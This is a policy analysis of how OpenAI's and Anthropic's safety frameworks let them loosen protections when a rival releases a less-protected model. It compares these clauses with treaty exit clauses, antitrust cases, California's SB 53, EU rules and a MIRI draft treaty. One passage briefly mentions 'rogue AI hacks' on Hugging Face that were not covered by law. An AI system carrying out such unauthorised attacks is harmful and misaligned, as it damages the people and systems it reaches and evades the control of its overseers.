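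An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. An American engineers' society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. The European Commission was more lenient in 2000, allowing makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing the least energy-efficient ones. AI companies could probably defend an agreement on common safety tests more easily than one on release dates.

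Governments could reduce the legal risk by approving an agreement or imposing the limits themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among leading labs, combined with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier, and promises detailed proposals on pacing later.

### When every developer adds a little risk

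Both companies' 2025 clauses rest on the marginal-risk argument that a second dangerous model adds little harm once a rival has released the first. Strict protections also inconvenience legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a model refuses to answer.

The argument is reasonable for one developer acting alone, but several developers may reason the same way. Suppose a careless release creates a risk of 100, and each of five other developers is willing to add up to 10 percent to the current risk. If each in turn adds the full 10 percent, the first raises the risk to 110, the second to 121 and the fifth to about 161, even though each considers its own contribution small.

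When companies weaken their protections to match a careless rival's, they also make the original mistake harder to correct. While only one company offers an unprotected model, a regulator can remove most of the danger by making that company fix it. Once five others have followed, fixing the first model achieves very little. Each of the six can then argue that tightening its own protections would make no difference.

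A developer could partly answer this objection by measuring the added risk against the level before the first careless release, and by asking what would happen if every developer with a similar clause used it. Neither company requires itself to do this, though Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the total.

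### What carries over from treaties

Several features of treaty clauses would still be useful in a company's policy. Trade authorities have to publish their findings before they impose a lasting safeguard measure, so others can dispute the evidence. Requiring notice gives outsiders time to respond. In 1938 the naval powers replaced their battleship limit with a higher one, which preserved some of their cooperation. An outside judge helped end the American steel tariffs of 2002. When Britain needed more destroyers in 1936, it did not gain the right to build more cruisers as well.

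The table scores the three AI texts on these features, with 1 point for yes and half a point for partly. The column for Anthropic's 2026 policy includes the policy's rules on risk reports, because Appendix A alone does not require an explanation when a duty lapses.

| Feature | OpenAI, section 4.3 (2025) | Anthropic, footnote 17 (2025) | Anthropic, Appendix A and risk reports (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
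| Public findings | Partly: must acknowledge the change and show that it is still stricter than the rival | Partly: must acknowledge the overall risk | Partly: must compare itself with rivals if it relies on marginal risk |
| Advance notice | No | Partly: must publish the change before it takes effect, with no minimum period | No |
| Floor | Partly: must stay above the rival | No | Partly: promises basic biological protections whatever rivals do |
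| Outside judge | No | No: the board consults the company's trust | Partly: outside reviewers can criticise some reports but cannot block a decision |
| Confined to the affected risk | Yes | No | No |
| Score out of 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The scores weight all five features equally. If only the floor and the outside judge counted, Anthropic's 2026 policy would come first. None of the texts gives anyone outside the company the power to stop it from loosening its protections.

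A company can also dissolve the internal team that acts as judge. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, although outside organisations are to help revise the framework.

### A rival with weak biological protections

Suppose a rival releases a model that can significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. When testers send it 100 dangerous requests, it answers 80. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a model with similar abilities that answers 2. The two companies' policies set different requirements for loosening their protections in response.

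| Text | What the company must show | What it must publish | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | The rival's model has High capability and lacks comparable protections; loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk | That it is making the change, and evidence that it is still stricter than the rival | Stronger biological protections than the rival's, and all its protections in other areas |
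| Anthropic, footnote 17 | The rival has passed the threshold without equivalent protections and poses a serious risk to the world | The changed policy and an acknowledgement of the overall risk | No specific protection, but it must press for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Appendix A gives no reason to loosen; a marginal-risk argument would need approval from the board and the trust if it played a major role | Any noteworthy change, and the comparison with rivals if it relies on marginal risk | Biological protections at least as strong as its current ones |

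The tests would provide much of the confirmation that OpenAI needs, but OpenAI would still have to decide what counts as comparable protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, calls the framework's standard for High capability "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Under the promise to stay stricter than the rival, OpenAI could let its own model answer as many as 79 of the 100 requests. Only its judgement about overall risk would prevent this. If the rival fixed its model three weeks later and it then answered only 1 request, the same promise would arguably require OpenAI to tighten its protections again, though the clause doesn't say so directly. Footnote 17 has no similar condition, so Anthropic could have left its protections weak after the rival improved.

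Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the strongest protection in this case, despite its middling score. The duties in Appendix A apply mainly to models that can automate AI research, so a rival's biological capabilities don't affect them. Anthropic instead lists its basic biological protections among the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do. These include filters at least as robust as its first ones, and it promises to maintain or improve them.

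The promise is less firm for more advanced weapons. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply at least its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It would probably recommend stronger security for the whole industry, but it doesn't promise to provide that security alone. The board can also rewrite the policy.

### What state and European laws add

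California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it somewhat harder for a company to change its promises quietly. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". Fines can reach $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

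Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework first and explain the change within 30 days, whereas a state leaving a treaty must keep complying until its notice period ends. SB 53 also sets no minimum level of protection, so the careless rival in the example could publish a weak framework and follow it.

OpenAI has also kept its competitor clause out of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote to comply with SB 53. The clause appears in its Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as a separate account of its own approach. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Either company could probably change its competitor clause without having to justify the change under California law.

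OpenAI's clause would be harder to use. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI not to deploy a model if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. These risks include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Invoking the clause in one document would not release OpenAI from its commitments in the other. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its assessments can draw on "insights from other deployed models", so a careless rival could still influence the result.

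Enforcement has only begun. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore possibly SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack in July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

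California's attorney general sued OpenAI over that attack under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, alleging that the company misled the public about its protections and failed to follow its own policies. If this argument succeeds, a company's statements about safety could bind it even though no other party gave anything in return, which could encourage companies to promise less.

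SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both are good arguments for publication, but publication alone does not stop companies from weakening their protections.

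New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

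Developers that sign the code must send their frameworks and any updates to the EU's AI Office, an outside reader with some power. OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Weaker biological protections could well require such an update.

Following these rules does not make a model safe. METR (2025) published a safety framework template based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

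### Exit clauses in AI treaties

An international agreement would supply the exchange of promises that company policies lack. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, lets any party leave about three months after giving notice, without stating a reason. This easy exit poses little risk because the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable AI systems may become, so a state that left would gain no head start.

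Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Its withdrawal article uses the supreme interests clause from nuclear treaties but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to help certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

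Requiring a government to show, before it withdraws, that it cannot build superintelligence is a response to the weakness that North Korea exposed in the NPT, where a state could build up what it needed for a weapon as a member and then leave. But the requirement removes most of the value of a withdrawal clause, because it would also apply to a government that wanted to leave because a rival was secretly building superintelligence. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, and one that had signed might prefer to cheat in secret.
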